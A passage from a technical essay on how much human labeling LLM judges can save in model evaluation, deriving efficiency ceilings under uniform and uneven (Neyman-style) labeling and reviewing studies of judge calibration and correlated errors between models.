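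If a weak judge gives binary verdicts and saves any labels under uniform labeling, it can save more under the square-root rule. The rule gains nothing only when v is the same for approved and rejected outputs, which happens in two cases. In the first, both groups have the same r, so the verdicts carry no information and save no labels under uniform labeling. In the second, approvals and rejections are equally reliable. If both are right 95% of the time, for example, the agreement rate is 95%, but the true score is lower because only 5% of the rejected outputs are good. Such a judge does not satisfy the weak-judge premise.

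### A ceiling for weak judges

How much more can it save? The algebra that limits uniform labeling to a factor of 2b also gives a limit for uneven labeling. A binary label's residual variance is at most 1/4, so √v is at most 1/2. Multiplying both sides by √v gives v ≤ √v/2, or √v ≥ 2v. Averaging over the pool,

E[√v] ≥ 2E[v].

Dorner and colleagues show that the soft agreement of a weak judge is at most b, which implies E[v] ≥ (1 − b)/2. Hence E[√v] is at least 1 − b, and

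efficiency factor = b(1 − b)/(E[√v])² ≤ b(1 − b)/(1 − b)² = b/(1 − b).

This ceiling comes from a short calculation with published formulas, and no paper appears to state it. Zhou and colleagues cite the two-fold bound and give the minimum variance under Neyman allocation, which are the main parts of the calculation, but they use the minimum variance to study sequential decisions.

| True score b | Highest factor, uniform labeling (2b) | Highest factor, uneven labeling (b/(1 − b)) | Most labels saved, uniform | Most labels saved, uneven |
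|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 4 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 19 | 47% | 95% |

The ceiling exceeds 2 only when b is greater than 2/3, so if a model gets fewer than two thirds of its items right, a weak judge can't save more than half the labels, however the evaluator distributes them.

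A different unbiased estimator wouldn't raise the ceiling. In a very large pool, the evaluator already knows how many items have each possible judge report and needs labels only to learn r for each group. With k labels from a group, no unbiased estimate of its r has a variance below v/k. Combining these bounds across groups gives the same sum that Neyman minimized. The bound also holds if the evaluator adjusts the quotas as labels arrive, with k replaced by the expected number of labels from the group.

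The ceiling is clearer in terms of the failure rate, 1 − b. Under the weak-judge premise, the standard error is at least (1 − b)/√n, so measuring the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes at least 100 labels. Without a judge, it takes 900 labels when the model fails on 10% of items and 9,900 when it fails on 1%. With the best weak judge and uniform labeling, it takes 500 and 5,000. With uneven labeling, both could in principle fall to 100, so rare failures would need no more labels than common ones.

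If the judge's soft error rate is ε times the model's error rate, with ε below 1, the limit is b/(ε²(1 − b)) for uneven labeling and 2b/ε for uniform labeling. Halving the judge's soft error rate therefore quadruples the limit for uneven labeling but only doubles it for uniform labeling.

### The judge that reaches the ceiling

The factor equals b/(1 − b) only if every item has v = 0 or v = 1/4 and the soft agreement is exactly b. Both conditions hold only when, given the judge's report, success is certain on a share 2b − 1 of the items and has probability one half on the rest, so no item is certain to fail.

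At b = 0.9, success is certain on 80% of the items and a coin flip on the other 20%. The evaluator takes the first group as good and puts all the labels into the second. The estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 × (share of good outputs among the labeled ones). With 100 labels, its standard error is 0.2 × 0.5/10 = 0.010, compared with 0.022 for the same judge with uniform labeling and 0.030 for uniform human labeling without a judge. The standard error is three times smaller than without a judge, so the factor is 3² = 9.

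An evaluator wouldn't want to leave the confident group unlabeled, because errors there would go undetected. But if 10 of the 100 labels go to the confident group and 90 to the doubtful one, the factor is still 8.1, as long as the confident group contains no bad outputs.

This judge doesn't have to report probabilities. The ideal weak judge from the two-fold bound fits the pattern with only yes-or-no verdicts, because its approvals are always right and its rejections are right half the time. An evaluator who knows this can use the verdicts themselves to measure uncertainty, treating approvals as certain and rejections as uncertain.

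Real judges may look very different. Here are the five judges from the earlier comparison, all grading a model with a true score of 0.9, with the best possible use of their verdicts:

| Judge | Agreement rate | Factor, uniform labeling | Factor, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weak judge | 90% | 1.80 | 9.00 |
| Running example | 88% | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| Right only where the model is right | 80% | 1.01 | 1.13 |
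| Approves 90% at random | 82% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approves everything | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge in the running example agrees with the humans almost as often as the ideal judge does, and it looks much more typical. Using it can't save half the labels, even with perfect knowledge of r. Most of the difference in savings between the two judges comes from the 300 bad outputs that the example judge approves, which leave some residual variance in a group of 8,400.

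### Why the bound can hold inside every stratum

A factor of 9 is consistent with the two-fold bound because the bound assumes uniform labeling, and here the labels are placed unevenly. The bound's other assumptions still hold: the estimate is unbiased, the labels are binary, the evaluator uses only the judge's verdict, and the judge is no better than the model.

The premise also holds within each stratum. Among the approved outputs, the true score and the agreement rate are both 100%, and among the rejected outputs, both are 50%. The factor within each stratum is only 1 because the judge gives every output there the same verdict.

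The overall gain comes from two other sources. The variance of a single label, 0.09, splits into 0.04 between the strata and 0.05 within them. Stratifying with proportional quotas removes the 0.04, which gives the factor of 1.8. But those quotas spend 80 of every 100 labels on outputs that are certain to be good. Moving those labels to the doubtful stratum, which contains all the remaining variance, gives it five times as many labels and cuts that variance by a further factor of 5, for a total of 1.8 × 5 = 9. A factor computed within a stratum can't include either gain, because it compares two estimates from the same stratum with the same number of labels. The low per-subject factors that Dorner and colleagues measured on MMLU therefore don't limit what uneven quotas could save overall.

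### Which baseline to compare with

The bound measures savings against uniform human labeling, so gains reported over a different baseline can make a method look better or worse than it is by that measure. Zrnic and Candès compare against both a "classical" baseline, which uses no predictions and matches the comparison in the bound, and a "uniform" baseline, which is plain PPI. In the running example, suppose the evaluator uses the judge's raw 0 or 1 as the prediction and distributes the labels in the best way for that prediction. The variance per label is then 0.078, compared with 0.116 for plain PPI and 0.09 for the plain human mean. The method saves 33% of the labels relative to plain PPI but only 14% relative to using no judge.

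A strong baseline has the opposite effect. If the score strata of Liu and colleagues are fine enough, their baseline of proportional quotas already has a variance of about E[v]/n, so changing the quotas adds only the extra gain. For the ideal weak judge, that gain would be 5, although the factor relative to uniform human labeling is 9. Multiplying the improvement by the baseline's efficiency factor makes it comparable with the bound. The running example has a uniform factor of 1.32, so uneven labeling would need an extra gain of 1.52 to reach 2, but the verdicts allow only 1.23.

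Papers also differ in whether they report precision as mean squared error or as confidence interval width. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports mean squared errors up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. For an unbiased estimate from a very large pool, uniform sampling would need up to 1.39 times as many labels to match that precision. If confidence intervals were 28% narrower instead, it would need 1.93 times as many, because width is proportional to the square root of the variance. To save half the labels, a method has to make the intervals 29% narrower at the same number of labels.

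### Small pools

These factors assume that humans label only a tiny part of the pool. Many benchmarks have a thousand items or fewer. In these, an item's chance of being labeled can reach 1, and the ratio of variances no longer equals the ratio of labels.

Suppose the aim is the model's score on exactly the N items in the pool. Labeling all of them would leave no error, so the variance of uniform human labeling is about b(1 − b)(1/n − 1/N), which falls faster than 1/n. Liu and colleagues use the same correction in each stratum. If a method's variance is F times lower than that of uniform labeling with the same n labels, then uniform labeling needs

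n × F/(1 + (F − 1) × n/N)

labels to match it. In one set of their experiments, Liu and colleagues collect 250 labels from pools of 1,000 answers. Halving the variance there is worth 400 uniform labels instead of 500, so the efficiency factor is 1.6 and the saving is 37.5%.

The ideal weak judge shows how far the two ratios can diverge. Take a pool of 1,000 items with b = 0.9, in which 200 items are doubtful and get all the labels:

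| Human labels | Ratio of variances | Uniform labels for the same precision | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8 | 167 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 375 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 643 | 6.4 |
| 200 | infinite | 1,000 | 5.0 |

The ratio of variances grows without limit while the saving in labels shrinks. At 200 labels, the humans have labeled every doubtful item and the score is exact, whereas uniform labeling needs all 1,000 labels to produce an exact score.

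Kim instead treats the pool as a sample from a wider population, as Dorner and colleagues do. This adds b(1 − b)/N to the variance of every method, including uniform human labeling, which changes the ratio of variances but not the number of uniform labels needed for the same precision. In Kim's formula, a small pool also limits the savings from uniform labeling with a judge. If the judge explains 70% of the variance in human ratings, matching 200 human labels takes 65 labels with a pool of 2,000 and 60 with an unlimited one.

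In the ideal judge's pool, the square-root rule would give some items a labeling chance above 1 if the evaluator had more than 200 labels. In general, it is best to label every item whose chance reaches 1 and spread the remaining labels over the others in proportion to √v, repeating this if more items reach 1. Liu and colleagues cap each quota at the size of its stratum and require at least two labels from each stratum. Kluger and Bates compute the chances and then adjust them to keep them away from 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues avoid the cap by drawing items with replacement and reusing the label when an item is drawn again, so there can be fewer labels than draws.

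Uniform labeling never needs more than N labels, so no method can have an efficiency factor above N/n. Even with a perfect judge, the factor can't exceed 4 when humans label a quarter of the pool, as in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, or 2 when they label half.

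## What the judge's uncertainty has to reveal

The ideal weak judge allows a factor of 9 because its verdicts divide the pool into 80% of items that are certain to be good and 20% that are coin flips. Real judges won't divide it so cleanly, so it matters how much worse the division can get. By the square-root rule, uneven labeling saves more than half the labels only if

E[√v] < √(b(1 − b)/2).

To save more than half the labels for a model with a true score of 0.9, the average of √v has to be below 0.212. Without a judge, √v is 0.3 for every item. The judge in the running example lowers the average only to 0.235, which limits it to a factor of 1.63. Getting below 0.212 requires a signal that separates a large group of items whose labels hardly vary from a small group whose labels vary a lot. The labels in the large group can be nearly all 1 or nearly all 0.

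Neither average accuracy nor calibration shows whether a judge provides this separation. A judge that reports 0.9 for every output of this model can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which outputs humans should label.

### Reported confidence is not the same as certainty

Residual variance v depends on the recalibrated probability r, which can be very different from the confidence the judge reports. Suppose the ideal weak judge gives a score of 0.99 to every output it approves and 0.01 to every output it rejects. An evaluator who took these scores at face value would calculate v as 0.0099 for every item, label uniformly, and get a factor of 1.8.

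A modest number of human labels would show that half of the rejected outputs are good. A confident rejection that is wrong half the time marks an item with the highest possible residual variance, 1/4. Once the evaluator has replaced the scores by the actual success rates, the factor of 9 is available again. (The evaluator has to recalibrate approvals and rejections separately. Sorting items by how far the score is from 0.5 would put them all in one group.)

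A badly miscalibrated score can still be useful, as long as different scores correspond to different values of r. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation, using a regression that learns from existing labels how reliable a judge's prediction is. When the simulated judge's confidence was inverted, so that it was most confident where it was least accurate, the regression learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error. It still achieved about 50 percentage points more of the possible error reduction than ranking by the spread of the judge's predictions. When the confidence carried no information, the advantage fell to 3.6 points.

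Lail also tested a real judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge received a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The error below, which can range from 0 to 2, is the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

| What the description revealed about the bias | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
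|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak information | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

With no information about a die, the judge predicted that it was fair and was nearly certain of it. When told only that the die was weighted, the judge made about equally bad predictions, but its confidence dropped to almost zero. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, and labeling the dice the judge was least confident about worked no better than labeling dice at random. This was an artificial task with one model and one prompt design, but the result is a good reason to check a confidence score against labels before using it to choose what to label.

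### A few errors among the confident items

The factor of 9 also assumes that the confident group contains no bad outputs. Suppose a share h of the confident approvals is wrong, while the doubtful 20% of the pool remain coin flips. The weak-judge premise still holds for every h, because the judge's agreement rate and the model's true score both equal 0.9 − 0.8h.

For h = 3%, the calculation goes like this:

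- The true score is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.876, so the variance of a single label is 0.876 × 0.124 = 0.1086.
- In the confident group, v = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 and √v = 0.171. In the doubtful group, √v = 0.5.
- The average of √v is 0.8 × 0.171 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.136 + 0.100 = 0.236.
- The best possible factor is 0.1086/0.236² = 1.94.

The items the judge is confident about now contribute 0.136 of the 0.236, so the best rule assigns them 58% of the labels. The last column of the table gives the factor for an evaluator who trusts the judge and assigns those items only 5% of the labels.

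| Confident approvals that are wrong | Factor, uniform labeling | Factor, best rule | Labels the best rule sends to confident items | Factor if they get 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 9.00 | 0% | 8.55 |
| 0.1% | 1.78 | 5.77 | 20% | 3.89 |
| 1% | 1.66 | 2.99 | 44% | 0.70 |
| 2.8% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 57% | 0.30 |
| 3% | 1.48 | 1.94 | 58% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.60 | 64% | 0.19 |

One hidden error per thousand confident approvals lowers the best factor from 9 to 5.8, and one per hundred lowers it to 3.0. Rare errors matter this much because the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a fifth of a coin flip's, and the effect is larger because there are four times as many confident items as doubtful ones.

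The best factor falls below 2 when about 2.8% of the confident approvals are wrong. This limit doesn't depend much on the size of the doubtful group. It is 2.1% if that group makes up a tenth of the pool, 2.8% if it makes up three tenths, and 2.3% if it makes up four tenths. In this setting, a judge whose confident approvals are wrong 5% of the time can't save half the labels.

The last column is more worrying, because the loss there comes from the evaluator's choice of quotas. At h = 3%, the variance per label is

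0.8² × 0.0291/0.05 + 0.2² × 0.25/0.95 = 0.372 + 0.011 = 0.383,

compared with 0.1086 for uniform human labeling without a judge. The evaluator would need three and a half times as many labels as someone who ignored the judge. Sending 5% of the labels to the confident group becomes worse than ignoring the judge once about one confident approval in 150 is wrong.

With 100 labels, this evaluator checks five confident outputs. In 86% of cases, all five are good. The estimate is then around 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02, and a typical interval misses the true score of 0.876. In the other 14%, a human finds at least one bad output, and each one lowers the estimate by 16 points. The estimator is unbiased because these outcomes balance on average, but someone who runs the evaluation once is likely to get an estimate that is either slightly too high or much too low.

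### What it costs to check

Collecting no human labels in the confident group removes the occasional wild estimate but introduces a bias of 0.8h. At h = 3%, the estimate centers on 0.900 instead of 0.876, and collecting more labels in the doubtful group only narrows the interval around the wrong value. From about 170 labels on, uniform human labeling without a judge has a smaller typical error. The evaluator can't detect this bias from the collected data, because all the labels come from doubtful items and are equally consistent with hidden error rates of 0% and 30%. Dorner and colleagues raise a related objection to judges that abstain when unsure. If abstentions are related to how well the evaluated model does, scoring only the remaining items can also bias the estimate.

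The evaluator therefore has to spend some human labels on items that look safe. How many depends on what they need to rule out. If m randomly drawn confident outputs all turn out to be good, the rule of three gives 3/m as an approximate 95% upper limit on the hidden error rate. To get this limit below 2.8%, where the best factor reaches 2, takes

3/0.028 ≈ 107 labels without a single failure.

The exact binomial calculation gives 106. If the humans find one failure, they need about 170 labels in total for the same assurance. To bring the limit below 1%, they need about 300 labels with no failures.

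The check can also reject a useful judge. If the hidden error rate is 1%, which would allow a factor of 3, 107 labels will still contain at least one failure about two thirds of the time.

In a small evaluation, checking confident items removes much of the saving. With the ideal weak judge, 100 labels on doubtful items give an estimate as precise as 900 uniform ones. Adding 107 labels on confident items brings the total to 207 and reduces the saving from a factor of 9 to 4.3, even though the checks find no errors. But the required number of checks doesn't grow with the evaluation. For a standard error one third as large, the evaluator needs 900 labels on doubtful items plus the same 107 checks, compared with 8,100 uniform labels, so the factor is 8.0. The checks also contribute to the estimate, since they are a random sample of the confident group.

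### When the judge and the model make the same mistake

When the judge grades by answering each question itself, it approves the wrong answers it shares with the model, often confidently. An evaluator who collects human labels only where the judge and the model disagree will find the mistakes that only one of them makes and miss the ones they share.

As an illustration, suppose that the judge and the model agree on 85% of items and that 93% of these agreed answers are right. On the other 15%, the model is right half the time. In a pool of 10,000:

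| | Items | Model right | Model wrong | v | √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and model agree | 8,500 | 7,905 | 595 | 0.065 | 0.255 |
| They disagree | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The true score and the judge's agreement rate are both 0.8655, so the weak-judge premise just holds. The variance of a single label is 0.1164. The average of v over the pool is 0.0928, so uniform labeling has a factor of 0.1164/0.0928 = 1.25. The average of √v is 0.292, so the best uneven labeling has a factor of 0.1164/0.292² = 1.37. The ceiling, b/(1 − b), is 6.4.

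Here, the model is wrong seven times as often when the judge disagrees with it as when the judge agrees. But 44% of the model's mistakes are among the answers the judge agrees with, and there are too many of those answers to label densely. For the method to save half the labels, the error rate among agreed answers would have to fall from 7% to about 2.5%.

A second AI judge could expose some of these mistakes, but how much it helps depends on how many it repeats. Suppose, generously, that it is right whenever it objects to an agreed answer. If it repeated half of the 595 shared mistakes, it would expose the other half and raise the best factor from 1.37 to 2.23. If it repeated 90% of them, it would expose about 60 and raise the factor only to 1.48.

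The available evidence is closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that score outputs against rubrics. On the classifiers' most confident errors, 96% and 86% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, whereas independent errors would have produced about half. These figures measure the overlap between judges, which could differ from the overlap between a judge and the model it grades. Larger panels also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, which again means paying for human labels on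 items where the AI models agree.

### Human disagreement and the judge's ignorance

A judge may be uncertain about an output because it lacks the knowledge to grade it, which Lail calls epistemic uncertainty, or because experts would disagree, which Lail calls aleatoric uncertainty. Lail's method separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels. A regression estimates that number from the labels already collected.

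Suppose a judge predicts, for each of two outputs, that half of the experts would approve. Its prediction for the first output carries as much weight as 100 labels, so one expert's approval moves the estimated approval rate from 0.500 to only 0.505. Its prediction for the second carries as much weight as two labels, so the same approval moves the estimate to 0.667. Before the new label, both outputs have the same entropy of the predicted distribution, which is the usual measure of uncertainty. Entropy combines disagreement among experts with the judge's uncertainty about the approval rate, so it can't show which estimate a label would change more.

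Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. Both kinds of uncertainty count equally in an unbiased estimate of a model's average score from a very large pool. The estimator takes each group's success rate from human labels, and those labels are equally noisy whether the experts split evenly on every output in the group or agree on each output but approve only half of them. The square-root rule therefore sends many labels to outputs that divide the experts, even though no single label can settle them. The evaluator could save these labels by trusting the judge's prediction that opinion is evenly split, but the estimate would be biased if that prediction was wrong.

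In a small pool, it does matter whether the judge is unsure because it lacks knowledge or because experts disagree. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, labeling all 200 doubtful items made the score exact. That works if the judge lacked knowledge and each item has one definite answer. But if the true score is the average opinion of all experts, and they are evenly split on each of the 200 items, one label per item still leaves a standard error of 0.2 × 0.5/√200, or 0.7 percentage points.

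Asking several experts about the same output is rarely the best way to reduce that error while unlabeled items remain. Suppose k experts label each item, for a total of n labels. The variance of the average is then

(k × variance between items + average disagreement within items)/n,

which is lowest at k = 1. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that points the same way for binary comparisons: under particular assumptions, a large enough budget is better spent on labeling more items than on relabeling the same ones. Repeated labels make sense when the evaluator has run out of new doubtful items or wants to know how divided the experts are.

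To improve predictions for individual items, the labels should go where the judge is ignorant. Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled the logical relation between two sentences for each of 3,113 pairs. Each method started with between 0 and 10 of these labels per pair, then chose a tenth of the pairs for further labeling. Ranking by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result of ranking by ignorance.

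This is because the regression gave the judge about the same weight on every pair, roughly that of five labels, so only the label counts made a difference. The experiment supports taking existing labels into account, but it doesn't yet show that an evaluator can tell from a judge's output where the judge lacks knowledge. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test this properly. The experiment also measured errors in the predictions for individual pairs, so it doesn't provide an efficiency factor for an average score.

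### Mixing in uniform labeling

Since an evaluator rarely knows how good the uncertainty signal is, most practical methods limit how far the labeling probabilities can depart from uniform. The simplest method, which Zrnic and Candès use, mixes the uncertainty-based rule with uniform labeling. Suppose the uncertainty-based rule sends 5% of the labels to the 80% of the pool where the judge is confident. Uniform labeling would send 80% there, so an equal mixture sends 42.5%. If 3% of the confident approvals are wrong, the mixture raises the factor from 0.28 to 1.77. If none are wrong, it lowers the factor from 8.55 to 5.18.

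Mixing uniform and uncertainty-based labeling in equal parts is an arbitrary choice, however. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the same opinion-survey data with other weights. The confidence intervals were slightly narrower with purely uniform labeling than with the equal mixture, and three other datasets showed similar patterns. They also prove that a learning rule that sets the labeling chance before looking at the item settles on the highest constant chance the budget allows. The proof doesn't apply to rules that use a signal about each item, but the measurements suggest that the uncertainty estimates in common use may add very little.

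Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the weight from data. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with any uncertainty-based rule and draw a path from it to uniform labeling, keeping the expected number of labels constant. The path can be a weighted average of the two labeling chances (linear) or a weighted product, rescaled to fit the budget (geometric). They recommend the geometric path.
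2. Label every item in an initial batch, called the burn-in, and use these labels to estimate the expected squared prediction error for each kind of item. The burn-in counts toward the budget.
3. For each point on the path, divide every item's estimated squared error by its labeling chance and average the results. This average is the part of the variance that depends on the labeling rule.
4. Choose the point where the average is lowest, after allowing for mistakes in the error estimates.

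In the example with 3% hidden errors, an evaluator who estimated the errors correctly would put a weight of 0.70 on uniform labeling along the linear path. This weight sends 58% of the labels to the confident group and achieves the full factor of 1.94. With more than two groups, the path usually doesn't include the best rule, but its best point can't be worse than either end.

The allowance for mistakes in step 4 is essential when the initial rule comes from the same error estimates. A rule that sets labeling chances in proportion to the estimated error size always looks optimal by those estimates, so without the allowance the method would give uniform labeling no weight. Li and colleagues therefore minimize the worst variance that could result if the estimated squared errors were off by a limited total amount. With their default measure of that total, the worst case adds a penalty proportional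 to the square root of the sum of 1/π² over all items, where π is an item's chance of being labeled. The penalty is smallest when all the chances are equal, so a larger allowance moves the rule toward uniform labeling. They set the size of the allowance by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out data.

They prove that, in large samples, the resulting variance is no higher than that of the initial rule or of uniform labeling, if the estimated weight converges to the best one. Uniform labeling here means plain PPI, which can be worse than the mean of the human labels alone, as in the running example. Like any other check, the burn-in can also miss hidden errors. Among 100 uniformly drawn labels, about 80 fall on confident items. If 1% of confident items are hidden errors, there is a 45% chance that the burn-in contains none of them, in which case the estimated error for the whole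 confident group will be too low.

### Learning the curve from uncertainty to labeling chance

OPAL, the method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, replaces the fixed rule with a learned smooth curve that maps each uncertainty score to a chance of being labeled. It models the logarithm of that chance as a spline, a chain of simple polynomial pieces that join smoothly. It then chooses the spline coefficients that minimize the estimated variance while staying within the budget and keeping every chance at or below 1. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can find the global optimum.

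If OPAL could choose each item's chance of being labeled separately, an item with a mistakenly tiny uncertainty score could almost never be labeled. The curve has only a few coefficients, so it can't bend sharply to follow a handful of extreme scores. It can also take shapes that a mixture with uniform labeling can't, such as staying flat at low scores and rising steeply later. OPAL doesn't require the curve to rise everywhere, because when the scores are noisy, items with somewhat lower scores may need more labels.

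Smoothing protects against noise in individual scores, but it can't correct a whole range of overconfident scores. Suppose the judge gives every confident approval a probability of 0.999 when only 97% of them are good. If the evaluator calculates expected errors from these probabilities, even the best curve will give the confident group about 20% of the labels when it should get 58%. The factor is then 1.04, so the judge provides almost no benefit. Human labels from the confident group would reveal the mistake, and OPAL can use them if the evaluator estimates the errors from a burn-in sample instead of taking them from the judge.

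## Measurements on benchmarks with known answers

On a benchmark with a complete answer key, an evaluator can calculate efficiency factors by counting, without drawing a sample. Dorner and colleagues tested their two-fold bound this way on three benchmarks.

### Judges from 2023 and 2024

For MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of the ten best models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard in July 2024 and ran Llama 3.1 405B themselves. The judge answers each question without reading the evaluated model's output, and it approves the model's answer if the two match. For each pair of judge and model, they computed the correlation ρ between labels and verdicts and the resulting limit, 1/(1 − ρ²). The limit stayed below 2, often far below, except when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

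MT-Bench compares the responses of six chatbots to the same prompts. The label is 1 if most human experts preferred the evaluated model's response to its rival's, and GPT-4's preference serves as the verdict. The factors came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. GPT-4 agrees with the experts about 85% of the time, far above the true score of 0.5 for a model that wins half its comparisons. The weak-judge premise therefore doesn't explain the limit for models near that score. Even so, if both of GPT-4's verdicts are equally reliable, 85% agreement gives a factor of only 0.25/(0.85 × 0.15) = 1.96, and reaching 2 would take 85.4%.

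On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison, Palmyra-X, graded the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

Another MMLU experiment used the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to the evaluated model's answer as the verdict. This raised the factor for every model. The factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

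All these factors are for uniform labeling, and a correlation isn't enough to convert them into factors for uneven labeling. The judge in the running example has a uniform factor of 1.32 and an uneven factor of 1.63. Another judge of the same model could reject every bad output along with 2,155 of the 9,000 good ones. Its uniform factor would also be 1.32, but all the residual variance would come from 32% of the pool, so uneven labeling could reach a factor of 4.2.

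### The test by subject

The separate factors that Dorner and colleagues computed for MMLU's 57 subjects cover four pairs of judge and model.

| Judge | Evaluated model | Subjects with a factor above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 (weaker) | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (weaker) | 1 of 57 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, most subjects had a higher factor than the benchmark as a whole, so its strengths in particular subjects helped a little. The average subject has only about 250 questions, which makes the individual factors noisy, and a few of the seven exceptions could be due to chance.

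The test shows that running PPI separately in each subject wouldn't have saved GPT-4's users more than half the labels compared with ordinary stratified sampling by subject. It doesn't measure what an evaluator gains by moving labels between subjects. If a model scored 97% in half the subjects and 79% in the other half, the best allocation of labels would give a factor of 1.26 without a judge.

The test is even less informative about strata built from the judge's own output, because a factor for a whole subject doesn't measure how reliable the judge's approvals and rejections are within that subject.

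The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies mostly report other quantities. Two of these quantities, how often strong models share a wrong answer and how often a judge's confident verdicts are wrong, largely determine how many labels uneven labeling can save.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the HELM version of MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

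More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. According to the HELM regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points, so using a judge from another company does little to reduce shared errors. The overlap was higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

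For a judge that grades by matching answers, the effect of this overlap on uneven labeling is easy to calculate. Expressing all four groups as shares of the pool,

average √v = √(approved good × approved bad) + √(rejected good × rejected bad),

and the factor is b(1 − b) divided by the square of this average.

In a hypothetical example, the judge has GPT-4's MMLU accuracy of 84%, the model gets 88% right, and both are wrong on the same 8% of questions. The table varies only how often their wrong answers match.

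| Same answer when both are wrong | Approved answers that are wrong | Factor, uniform labeling | Factor, best uneven labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance) | 3.2% | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| 60% (HELM average) | 5.7% | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 74% (two accurate models) | 6.9% | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 8.0% | 1.11 | 1.18 |

In the first row, the judge's agreement rate is 89%, so this case narrowly fails the premise that the judge is weaker than the model, and the factor still doesn't reach 2. The result also depends on how often the judge and the model are both wrong. If that happened on only 4% of the questions, the values in the second row would be 1.38 and 1.80.

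Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers also had nine judges grade free-text answers to difficult exam questions without giving them an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

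In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate on the free-text version, at least 30 of every 71 approvals were wrong, which limits the possible savings. Even if the judge approved every right answer, the factors would be 1.40 with uniform labeling and 1.97 with uneven labeling.

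Newer models still share errors, though some pairs share far more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the answer pairs in which at least one was wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this share ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs of models. Some of the spread comes from differences in accuracy, since a very good model has few errors to share with a poor one.

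Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict the overlap without an answer key. They measured how much one model's ordinary prose helps a compression program shorten another's, after removing the effect of which characters each model uses. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. An evaluator could use such a test to choose a judge before paying for any labels.

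### What error correlations between frontier models imply

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 overlapped when the models picked the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of these comparisons with known answers, the three models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time, and the average correlation was 0.60.

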